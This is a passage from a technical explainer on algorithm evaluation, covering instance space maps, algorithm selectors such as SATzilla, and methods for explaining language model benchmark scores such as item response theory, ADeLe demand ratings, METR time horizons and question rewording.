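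Seven of the 26 candidate features define the map. Nearly all algorithms had low errors at the top right, where datasets have many rows, many rows per column and little redundancy among the inputs. Most had high errors at the bottom left, where the opposite holds. Many of the time series are there because their inputs are earlier values of the same series, which largely repeat one another. At the top left, the output changes smoothly and almost linearly with the inputs. Decision-tree methods did badly there, perhaps because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps.

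Muñoz and colleagues kept eight algorithms for the map. These four had good results on the most datasets (all figures in per cent):

| Algorithm | Datasets with good results | Footprint area | Density | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 44.7 | 77.3 | 120.9 | 47.6 |
| Bayesian ARD | 29.7 | 37.7 | 24.0 | 86.8 |
| Bagging | 23.5 | 1.0 | 108.0 | 83.3 |
| Random forest | 23.3 | 2.7 | 99.2 | 71.3 |

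Bayesian ARD, a linear method, improves most when algorithms are judged by their footprints on the map. Its footprint covers 38% of the map but contains only about 9% of the datasets (area multiplied by density). An average over all datasets therefore gives its strength there little weight, but that strength matters a lot to someone with similar data. Bagging and random forest, two similar tree-based methods, drop the most. They rank third and fourth by number of good results but have tiny footprints, and each was the only good algorithm on 1.3% of the datasets.

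Gradient boosting has the largest footprint, but the footprint's purity is hardly higher than gradient boosting's success rate over the whole collection. Knowing that a dataset lies inside the footprint therefore barely helps predict whether gradient boosting will be among the best. All these percentages also depend on the collection, in which 89% of the datasets come from functions for testing optimisers.

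### Making instances for empty places

Once evaluators have found an empty place on the map, they can try to generate an instance that belongs there. For classification, the 2018 researchers used this procedure:

1. Choose a target, either a point on the map or a full list of feature values.
2. Describe a dataset as a set of overlapping clouds of points, each with a centre and a spread, and assign each cloud to a class.
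3. Draw a sample from the clouds, compute its features and measure how far they are from the target.
4. Let an optimisation algorithm adjust the clouds, and repeat from step 3 until the features match or the computing budget runs out.

They tested the procedure by trying to imitate Iris, a classic dataset with four measurements on each of 150 flowers from three species. The classifiers' error rates on the imitations differed from those on Iris by 3.0% on average. For most classifiers, the difference was larger when the features matched less closely. This is some evidence that the features capture the properties that affect the classifiers' error rates, at least for datasets similar to Iris.

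Next, the researchers tried to generate datasets the same size as Iris at targets spread across the map. Many of the new datasets ended up far from Iris, but some never reached their targets. The researchers could not tell whether those targets were impossible for a dataset of that size or needed more computing time, so an empty place on a map is not necessarily a fault in the suite. The method also produces only numerical columns, so it cannot imitate a dataset with categories such as people's occupations.

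In optimisation, researchers often generate test instances with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of instances, gives each a fitness value and combines the fitter ones to make the next generation. Fitness can measure how close an instance is to a chosen point in the feature space or how hard it is for a chosen algorithm. Bowly (2014) applied this method to graph colouring because random graphs had not provided enough useful data to separate the graphs that suit one algorithm from those that suit another.

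*HAWKS* (Shand, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2021) offers a similar choice for clustering, the task of finding groups in unlabelled data. The software can evolve datasets towards chosen properties or towards the largest possible difference in performance between two algorithms. Artificial data is especially useful for clustering because its makers know the correct groups, which researchers can rarely establish for real data.

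Instances evolved to separate two algorithms can reveal what each does badly, but they cannot show which is better overall. Adding generated instances to a suite also changes how much each kind of instance counts toward the average, so it is safer to report results on generated and collected instances separately.

### Single best, virtual best and the gap between them

The same data can also help choose an algorithm for a new instance, if features predict performance on instances outside the original collection. Smith-Miles, Baatar and colleagues (2014) tested this on graph colouring in *Towards Objective Measures of Algorithm Performance Across Instance Space*. They revisited an earlier comparison of colouring methods and found regions of the map where a method's performance differed significantly from its average. They could predict performance on unseen instances with high accuracy from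 the properties of the graphs.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a large benefit, which depends on how much the algorithms differ. Evaluators therefore compare a selector with two reference points. The *single best* is the one algorithm with the best average. The *virtual best* is an ideal selector that always picks the best algorithm for each instance. No selector can do better than the virtual best of the algorithms it chooses from, and a selector that does worse than the single best is useless. If m is an average that should be as low as possible, the share of the gap that a selector closes is

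gap closed = (m_single − m_selector) / (m_single − m_virtual).

A selector that matches the single best scores 0, and one that matches the virtual best scores 1. For the two timetabling programs, Smith-Miles and Muñoz report:

| Choice | Mean conflicts | Best or tied for best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always SACP | 959.183 | 70.6 |
| Always TSCS (single best) | 949.931 | 74.4 |
| Selector | 948.940 | 87.7 |
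| Virtual best | 948.113 | 100 |

The selector removes 0.991 of the 1.818 conflicts that separate the single best algorithm from the virtual best, or about 55% of the gap. But this reduces the single best's average by only 0.1%, and even perfect selection would reduce it by only 0.2%.

The 55% measures the quality of the selector, so researchers can use it to compare selectors. A university deciding whether to install a selector needs the 0.1%, which measures how much the choice of algorithm matters. The 55% alone would lead a reader to expect much better timetables, and someone who saw only the 0.1% might conclude that the selector had learned nothing.

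The percentages in the last column make the benefit look larger because they count every win equally, however narrow. TSCS is worse than SACP on about a quarter of the instances. If we attribute its average excess of 1.818 conflicts to those instances alone, it loses by an average of about seven conflicts on them. The same calculation for SACP gives about 38. TSCS is therefore a safe choice even where it is not the best one, but we cannot see this from the 74.4% and 70.6%.

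The mean can mislead in the other direction, because the few instances with thousands of conflicts dominate it. A university would notice if its timetable improved from ten conflicts to three, but that improvement would hardly change a mean of 950. Reporting the relative improvement on each instance would show such cases.

A simpler option for a university that makes one timetable a term is to run both programs and keep the better result. This achieves the virtual best but takes twice the computing time.

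The regression study shows how far a selector's success rate and its average can diverge:

| Choice | Mean error | Within 5% of the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Adaboost | 0.211 | 12.2 |
| Always gradient boosting | 0.260 | 44.7 |
| Selector | 0.258 | 56.2 |
| Virtual best | 0.118 | 100 |

Muñoz and colleagues write that their selector did better than any one algorithm used every time. It did have a higher success rate, but Adaboost had a lower mean error than the selector. With Adaboost as the single best algorithm, the gap closed is (0.211 − 0.258) / (0.211 − 0.118), or about −51%. With gradient boosting instead, the gap closed would be 1%.

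Adaboost was rarely among the best algorithms but seems to have avoided very large errors. The standard deviation of its errors was 0.48, against 2.49 for the selector, which suggests that the selector occasionally chose an algorithm that failed badly. The selector had learned only whether each algorithm's result was good, so it treated a result 6% above the lowest error the same as one a hundred times higher. A selector that predicts the size of the error could account for such differences.

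### SATzilla

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) made the same criticism of selectors that treat all mistakes alike. Their system, SATzilla, chooses a solver for a satisfiability problem by predicting how long each candidate would take. It did well in solver competitions in the 2000s and became a standard example of algorithm selection.

The version for the 2007 competition had seven candidate solvers. The table gives the percentage of instances that four of them solved within 1,200 seconds, leaving out instances that none of the seven could solve:

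| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85 | 80 | 42 |
| Kcnfs06 | 81 | 33 | 13 |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62 | 73 | 76 |
| Eureka | 40 | 59 | 84 |

March_dl04 was the best single solver over all three categories combined, but it solved only half as many industrial instances as Eureka. The usual practice of keeping only the solver with the best average, which Xu and colleagues call "winner-take-all", would have discarded Eureka.

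For a new instance, SATzilla works like this:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the instance is easy.
2. If they fail, it computes the features. If this takes more than 60 seconds, it gives up and runs a backup solver.
3. It predicts the running time of each candidate from the features.
4. It runs the candidate with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it tries the next one.

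In the first step on random instances, March_dl04 solved 47.8% within five seconds, and a second solver solved 28.8% of the rest within two seconds. Together they solved about 63% of the instances before SATzilla computed any features, so the prediction models were needed only for the harder ones that remained.

Xu and colleagues started with 84 known features, dropped those that were slow to compute or unstable, and kept 48. The remaining features include the ratio of clauses to variables and the results of short trial runs. The models predict the logarithm of the running time because running times vary widely. On this scale, predicting 10 seconds for a run of 1 second is as large an error as predicting 1,000 seconds for a run of 100 seconds.

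In its basic form, each model is a weighted sum of selected features and products of two features. The products allow for interactions between features. The weights are

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀy.

Φ has a row of features and their products for each training instance, y contains the logarithms of the running times, and I is the identity matrix. The small constant δ, here 0.001, discourages extreme weights. SATzilla fits separate models to instances with and without a solution and combines the models' predictions according to how likely the new instance is to have a solution.

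Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 1,200 seconds, so they knew only that the unfinished runs would have taken longer. They fitted a model with 1,200 seconds as a provisional value for these runs, used it to estimate their full running times, and refitted it with the estimates. They repeated this until the results settled. Leaving the unfinished runs out or keeping them at 1,200 seconds would make a solver look faster than it is.

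Adding solvers did not always help. For random instances, the best combination used only three of the seven. A solver that is occasionally the fastest improves the virtual best, but an imperfect model may also select it when another solver would be faster.

An early version of SATzilla took two second places and one third place in the 2003 competition. In 2007, when more than 30 solvers took part, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. It was weak on random instances that have a solution, where local search solvers, which start from a complete assignment and repair it, dominated. SATzilla used a local search solver only for the two-second trial and had none among its main candidates, so it could not choose one in the main selection, however accurate its predictions were.

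The developers later trained a new version on solvers from the 2011 competition. On application instances, it closed 27.7% of the gap between the gold medallist and the virtual best solver. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) describes a selector that finds the most similar past instances and chooses a solver based on how the solvers performed on them. Nikolić considered it both simpler and more efficient than SATzilla.

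### When selection costs more than it saves

If the aim is to save time, selection pays only when

time to compute features + time of the chosen algorithm < time of the single best,

on average over the instances. Suppose the single best takes 100 seconds and the virtual best 60, and a selector closes half of the gap. The chosen algorithms then take 80 seconds. If the features take 10 seconds to compute, the user saves 10 seconds per instance, but if they take 30, the user loses 10.

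*Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem*, from late 2025, compared five algorithms on 6,138 graphs, mostly small ones from records of collaborations between researchers and between actors. The choice of algorithm mattered little in some cases and a lot in others. MOMC was the best algorithm on 74.7% of the graphs, so always picking it would be right about three times out of four.

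Choosing among the algorithms could also save hardly any time, because running all five on every graph took 2,157 seconds in total, or about a third of a second per graph. No algorithm took more than 7.4 seconds on any graph, but the features of three graphs took over a minute to compute. For those three, running all five algorithms one after another would have been quicker than computing the features.

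The researchers then applied their selector to 34 much harder graphs from two older benchmarks. These graphs had a median of 945 points, compared with 47 in the first collection, and several algorithms reached the 1,800-second limit, so choosing well could now save half an hour. But most of the graphs lay in a different part of the map from those used to train the selector, where it had little data to base a choice on.

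MOMC, the single best algorithm on the small graphs, was the best on no more than six of the 34 graphs here. FastWClq, which had been the best on only 23 of the 6,138 small graphs, was the best on at least 20. The selector picked the best algorithm for at most 27 of the 34 graphs, or 79%, which is far better than always choosing MOMC. The paper gives the figure as 30, or 88%, but its list of results contains at least seven graphs on which the selector's choice was not the best. The results show that a selector can work on unfamiliar instances, but nobody could have known that it would work on these before running the algorithms on them.

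The result also depends on an unusual definition of "best". Although the aim is to find the largest fully connected group, the study scores each algorithm by

(time / longest time of any algorithm) / (group size / largest group found by any algorithm),

where lower is better. If one algorithm finds a group of 80 in 80 seconds and another finds a group of 100 in 160 seconds, the first scores 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the second scores 1. The faster algorithm wins with a smaller group. On one graph with 945 points, the "best" algorithm found a group of 32 in 42 seconds, although another algorithm found a group of 45. Someone who needs the largest group would have to train the selector on a different measure.

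Before trusting the recommendation for an unfamiliar instance, users can check where the instance lands on the map. If no instances with known results are nearby, they can run several algorithms briefly and continue with the most promising one. Adding the instance and its results to the collection starts to fill the gap.

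## Explaining language model scores by the properties of the questions

A program can count the clashes in a timetable or the clauses in a formula, but questions for a language model have fewer properties that a program can count. Their length is easy to measure, but a short question can be much harder than a long one. Researchers therefore either estimate a question's difficulty from the results of many models or rate what the question requires before any model has answered it.

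### Item response theory

Designers of school and aptitude tests have long estimated difficulty from results, using a family of statistical models called item response theory. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, apply the two-parameter version to language models. The chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and the slope a, called discrimination, measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve but fits it to benchmark averages, while here it is fitted to individual right and wrong answers. On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance.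 If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and the models' answers to the item would be much weaker evidence of which model is better.

A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, which is 25% for a question with four options.

A difficulty estimated this way only summarizes results. A high b means few models answered the item correctly, but the reason could be an obscure fact, a long calculation or a mistake in the answer key. A new question has no b until models have tried it. The estimates also depend on which models were tested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) that the estimates can change whenever someone adds a new set of models, which happens every few months.

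The formula also assumes that the model with the higher θ has the better chance on every item, so it cannot describe two models with different strengths, like the timetabling programs that failed at different universities.

### Models with similar scores on BIG-Bench Hard

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult tasks taken from BIG-bench. They could do this because Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had kept every model's result on every item for its leaderboard.

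Their method places models and items together on a two-dimensional map and sets

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − distance between model and item,

where β is the item's easiness. The left side is the log odds, which is 0 when the chance is 50%. If θ is 1 and β is 0.5, a model at a distance of 0.5 from the item has log odds of 1, or a chance of 73%. Another model with the same θ but a distance of 2.5 has log odds of −1, or 27%.

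In instance space analysis, an instance's position comes from its features. Here it comes only from the results, so the researchers have to find out afterwards what neighbouring items have in common. Often it was the correct answer. In a task about following directions, for example, the 145 items with the answer "No" lay in one part of the map and the 105 with the answer "Yes" in another. Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, shows what can lie behind such a split. These are the numbers of items that three models answered correctly:

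| Model | "Yes" items (122) | "No" items (128) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 48.8 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 51.2 |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 91.6 |

A program that ignored the questions and always answered "Yes" would get the same result as BgGPT. A reader could not tell this from the average of 48.8% or from an ability estimate based on it.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much better or worse each model does on items with a particular correct answer. They compare a small Phi-3 model with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters. Phi answered 3,253 items correctly and DeepSeek 3,239, a difference of 14. But on 2,158 items only one of them was right, so Phi alone solved 1,086 items and DeepSeek alone solved 1,072. Their accuracy also differs widely between tasks (in per cent):

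| Items | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Order of adjectives | 92.0 | 56.0 |
| Counting objects | 39.2 | 61.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6 | 55.6 |

According to the estimates, the correct-answer effects raised Phi's average log odds by 0.84 and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.30. DeepSeek's largest average drop was 2.24, on yes-or-no items, which is enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 10%. With these effects included, Phi ranked 396th and DeepSeek 344th among the 1,348 models. Without them, Phi fell to 814th and DeepSeek rose to 97th.

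These two are extreme cases. The median model moved 61 places, and only 22 when the researchers let each model's tendency vary by task. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the right one, because "Yes" items may differ from "No" items in content, so part of what the adjustment removes could be real skill.

Another experiment, in which 18 models answered 2,399 multiple-choice items from four benchmarks, gives a further reason for caution. The evaluator compared the probabilities that a model gave either to the letters (A, B, C, D) or to the full text of the options. With the same prompt, items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the evaluator used the letters. Adjusting the letter-based ranking lowered its correlation with the ranking from option text, shown without letters, from 0.98 to 0.90. The correlation should have risen if the adjustment removed only the extra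 clustering caused by using letters. Luo and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to decide what they want to measure before they can prefer one ranking to another.

Correct answers do not account for all the differences between models. In a separate test with 100 models, Luo and colleagues let each model's success rate vary by task and correct answer. Adding the distances on the map still improved predictions of held-out results in all ten rounds.

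### What makes MMLU questions hard

Paquin and Jain tried to explain estimated difficulties by the text of the questions. They used the results of 1,000 openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty with the two-parameter formula and then measured nine features of its text, including the length of the chain of reasoning that it seems to require, the rarity of its words and the share of words that are names. The table shows how much of the variation in difficulty different kinds of information explain on held-out questions:

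| Information | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6 |
| Nine text features | 3.3 |
| Sentence encoder | 12.7 |
| Subject only | 13.5 |
| Sentence encoder and subject | 16.0 |

A sentence encoder is a small language model that turns a text, here the question with its answer options, into a list of numbers. These numbers explained less of the difficulty than the question's subject, such as law or physics. Paquin and Jain conclude that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they fitted only a linear formula to the output of one small encoder. A stronger model that can work through the question might recognise difficulties that the encoder misses.

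They also argue that MMLU mainly tests the recall of facts, and that it combines two abilities that evaluators should report separately. To separate these roughly, they compare questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with the rest, which make up 78% of the test. The features explained 7.3% of the variation in difficulty in STEM and 3.6% elsewhere, but gaps this large were not unusual when they grouped whole subjects at random. After they accounted for the grouping of questions into subjects, only one feature's effect clearly differed. Questions with a higher share of names were harder in STEM, but the share of names made no difference elsewhere.

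The two abilities are also very closely related, with a correlation of 0.965. A statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability, so they are not identical, but few users would notice the difference. Paquin and Jain warn that 11 of the 50 language models with the best overall scores (22%) drop out of the top 50 on STEM questions alone. But the STEM part is shorter, so its ranking is noisier. Ranking the models on a random set of questions of the same size displaced 14% of the top 50, and ranking them on random groups of whole subjects displaced 22%, the same share as STEM. The displacement is therefore not evidence that STEM questions in particular test something different.

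Paquin and Jain's analysis of reasoning shows how guessing can produce a false pattern. At first, stronger models seemed to lose far more accuracy than weak ones when questions required longer chains of reasoning. The correlation between a model's ability and the effect of reasoning on its accuracy was −0.77. But a weak model that already scores near the guessing rate of 25% can't lose much more accuracy. When Paquin and Jain simulated answers with a guessing floor and no real link between ability and the effect of reasoning, the correlation was −0.90. They then built the floor into the formula and found that stronger models do lose more, but only slightly. One standard deviation more reasoning lowered the term a(θ − b) by 0.30 for an average model and by 0.39 for a model one unit of ability above average.

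### Rating the demands of each item

Zhou and colleagues use a stronger reader than a sentence encoder. They have a large language model rate how much of each ability or kind of knowledge an item requires, which they call its demand level. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It works like this:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every item with 18 rubrics. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how much work it involves). A separate rating from 0 to 100 measures how hard it is to guess the answer.
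2. The model under test answers all the items, and two language models grade its answers.
3. For each rubric and level, the researchers calculate the share of correct answers. They use only items on which no other demand is higher, so an item with a 3 for logic and a 4 for natural science does not count towards the results for logic.
4. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.
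5. They train an assessor, a second model that predicts from the ratings whether the model under test will answer a given item correctly.

The same item can have very different ratings on different rubrics. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, one has to understand that she falsely believes it is still in the basket. The puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it requires no quantitative reasoning. To make levels comparable across rubrics, Zhou and colleagues use a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can solve an item, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They have not checked these proportions on people.

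They applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly published in 2024. For Llama-3.1-405B, natural science was the highest demand, or tied for highest, on about 3,785 items. The model answered 62% of these correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is its ability. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower the average to below 40%, but it would not change the success rate at each level or the ability.

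The curve uses the m's from the weighted sum and ignores the w's. As before, this works only if the items within each level are alike. A level 4 science item may also require level 4 reasoning, and a battery with more such items would give a different curve. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they estimate depend on how the demands occur together in their collection.

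Comparing abilities with demands can explain results that seem contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Its accuracy on four benchmarks that all claim to test reasoning ranges from 13% to 91%:

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5 | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8 | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard |
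| GPQA | 59.1 | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3 | Reasoning at around level 4, in part level 5 |

The first and last results both fit a model that can handle reasoning demands up to about level 4. A reader might conclude from the first result alone that the model reasons well, or from the last alone that it cannot reason.

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its makers intended. Zhou and colleagues require the demand a benchmark is meant to test to have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the questions cover a range of levels. All other demands should have means below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. The questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning, for instance, differed mainly in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences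 they required. The researchers chose these thresholds, and looser ones could reduce the number of benchmarks that fail.

### Predicting single answers

The assessor is a random forest whose inputs are the 18 demand levels and the rating for guessing. Zhou and colleagues train a separate assessor for each language model. They measure how well it separates successes from failures by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the assessor predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen item the language model answered correctly than for a randomly chosen item it got wrong.

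Suppose the assessor predicts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three items that the model solves, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two that it fails. The success has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking every success above every failure gives 1. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every item gives 0.5, because it never ranks one item above another.

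The assessor's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones, was 0.84 on held-out items from tasks it had seen, 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues held out entire tasks, and 0.75 when they held out entire benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also realistic, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

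Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The *Nature* paper reports an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models, but AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

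Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model with eight billion parameters to predict success directly from the text of the question. On familiar tasks, it did about as well as the random forest that used the ratings. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and its performance dropped much more than the random forest's on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest took about four seconds per model once the ratings existed.

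To find out how much the individual ratings contribute, Zhou and colleagues also trained assessors with fewer inputs:

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

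For the last row, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings predicts results better than this single rating, by 0.11 on familiar tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Most of the ability to predict results on an unfamiliar benchmark therefore comes from a general sense of difficulty. The reason for using 18 rubrics is that a single rating cannot show whether a model lacks knowledge of chemistry or skill in logic.

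The three ratings in the third row are unrelated to ability or knowledge, but they predict results fairly well. Models do better on questions that look familiar, involve less work or let them guess from multiple choices. Differences between benchmark scores may partly reflect such choices of format.

An assessor can also help choose a model for each question, much as SATzilla chooses a solver for each formula. In both cases, obtaining the features takes compute. Rating one new question requires 18 answers from GPT-4o, each with written reasoning, so letting two small models answer the question and comparing the results may take less compute.

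### Objections to the ratings

The most obvious weakness is that a language model supplies the ratings. People could hardly do it at this scale, because rating 50 items on one rubric took a person 30 to 60 minutes, so the study's nearly 290,000 ratings would have taken one person roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items for each rubric, with three people per item, and then discussed and settled their larger disagreements. They compared the results with GPT-4o's ratings using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and usually counts as good above 0.7. The index ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. Because the raters were authors of the paper, outsiders might understand the rubrics differently.

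GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also one of the 15 models tested, and it was the most predictable. This may be because it rates items as easy when it can solve them. To check, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with other models. The AUROC hardly changed with DeepSeek-V3 (0.84, 0.81 and 0.74) and fell to 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71 with a much smaller Llama model. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on familiar tasks, so self-rating does not explain its lead. The researchers removed about 12% of the items because two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which may have made it more predictable.

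Another problem is that many demands are correlated. Items that require more abstraction usually also require more logical reasoning and critical thinking, with correlations above 0.8. The researchers reply that most correlations are low or moderate, and that two demands are distinct if a task could require one without the other. This is a good reason to keep separate rubrics, but it does not help interpret these data. If nearly all items that demand a lot of abstraction also demand a lot of logic, only a factorial experiment with new items could show which of the two a model lacks.

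Zhou and colleagues think gaps in their collection caused the drop to 0.75 on new benchmarks. The 20 benchmarks differ so much in their demands that holding one back can leave the assessor with few similar items to learn from. They expect the assessor to predict results on new benchmarks as well as on familiar tasks once its training items cover all combinations of demands. They have not yet tested this, and with 18 demands the number of combinations is enormous.

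The drop is largest for strong models. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.67 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues point to a lack of very hard items, on which such models would fail more often. Some estimated abilities lie above 5, beyond the highest level in the rubrics, and depend on the researchers' assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

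None of the models is newer than January 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Microsoft mentions gains for GPT-5 on logic, mathematics and the interpretation of users' intentions, but gives no figures. The method does not depend on the age of the models, because it estimates each model's abilities only from that model's results. For current models, however, the researchers would need to extend the rubrics beyond level 5 and find items that are hard enough.

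### Task length as a single feature

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a much simpler feature, the time that a skilled person needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), mainly for software tasks. They fit the curve

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time the task takes people and β is the slope. The value h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half of the time. This resembles the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. The advantage is that an evaluator can measure t without running any AI model.

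Suppose a model has a horizon of 50 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Its chance of success on a 50-minute task is 50%. On a 10-minute task, log₂ 50 − log₂ 10 is 2.32, so the chance is 80%. On a 250-minute task, it is 20%. The model therefore can't be trusted to complete every task shorter than its horizon.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have much longer horizons.

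The main criticism is that length is only one property of a task. One task may take an hour because it involves a lot of routine typing and another because it requires a single difficult idea, and one may be much easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those with unclear instructions or no quick feedback. Most of their tasks were tidy enough for a program to grade, so the horizon they measured may be longer than the horizon for everyday work. The horizon also depends on which people are timed, since someone who knows a piece of software can repair it much faster than a newcomer. Very long horizons are harder to measure because people have to be paid to do tasks that take days.

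### The same question in other words

Even a complete list of demands would not explain every result. Zhou and colleagues note that two wordings of a question usually have the same demand levels, yet a model may answer only one of them correctly. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It defines the accessibility of a question as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly.

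Their study covers six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and two other language models checked that the meaning had stayed the same. People who reviewed 1,072 rewordings agreed with the checks 97% to 98% of the time. Most questions ended up with seven to ten wordings.

If a model receives k random wordings of a question with accessibility A, its chance of answering at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − A)^k, and its chance of answering all of them correctly is A^k. Faghih and colleagues call the averages of these chances over all questions Access@k and Reliable@k. Two invented models illustrate how much these averages can differ. Model 1 answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. Model 2 has an accessibility of one half on every question.

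| | Mean (%) | Access@5 (%) | Reliable@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 96.9 | 3.1 |

A programmer whose software tests every answer and can ask again would prefer Model 2. A company that sends answers to customers unchecked would prefer Model 1, whose answers do not depend on how a customer phrases the question.

Among 118 pairs of real models whose means differed by at most two points, 53% had one model ahead on Access@5 and the other ahead on Reliable@5. This is less surprising than it sounds, because for two wordings the measures always add up to twice the mean (1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A). If two models have exactly the same mean, the one with the higher Access@2 must therefore have the lower Reliable@2. The size of the differences matters more, and both differences exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest case was on MMLU, where Llama-3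 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had means within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

Language models can also give different answers to an identical question, because they choose their words partly at random. To separate this from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. An evaluator who only repeats the original wording will therefore overestimate how reliable a model is for users who phrase the question differently.

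An average can also hide changes within a single model. Qwen3 models can optionally write out their reasoning before they answer. Across six model sizes, turning this on lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points on average. But accessibility rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%, and the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording dropped by 10.9 points.

A language model wrote the rewordings, which may not match the way people really ask. Faghih and colleagues gave every wording the same weight, although some are surely more common than others. Testing several wordings need not take more answers than an ordinary run. On five of the six benchmarks, asking half of the questions in two wordings each estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy.

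## Checking that a pattern is real

Suppose a timetabling program solves 83 of 100 instances with roomy buildings and 16 of 20 with crowded ones. The program may be slightly worse when rooms are crowded, or the 20 crowded instances may happen to be harder for other reasons.

### Small slices

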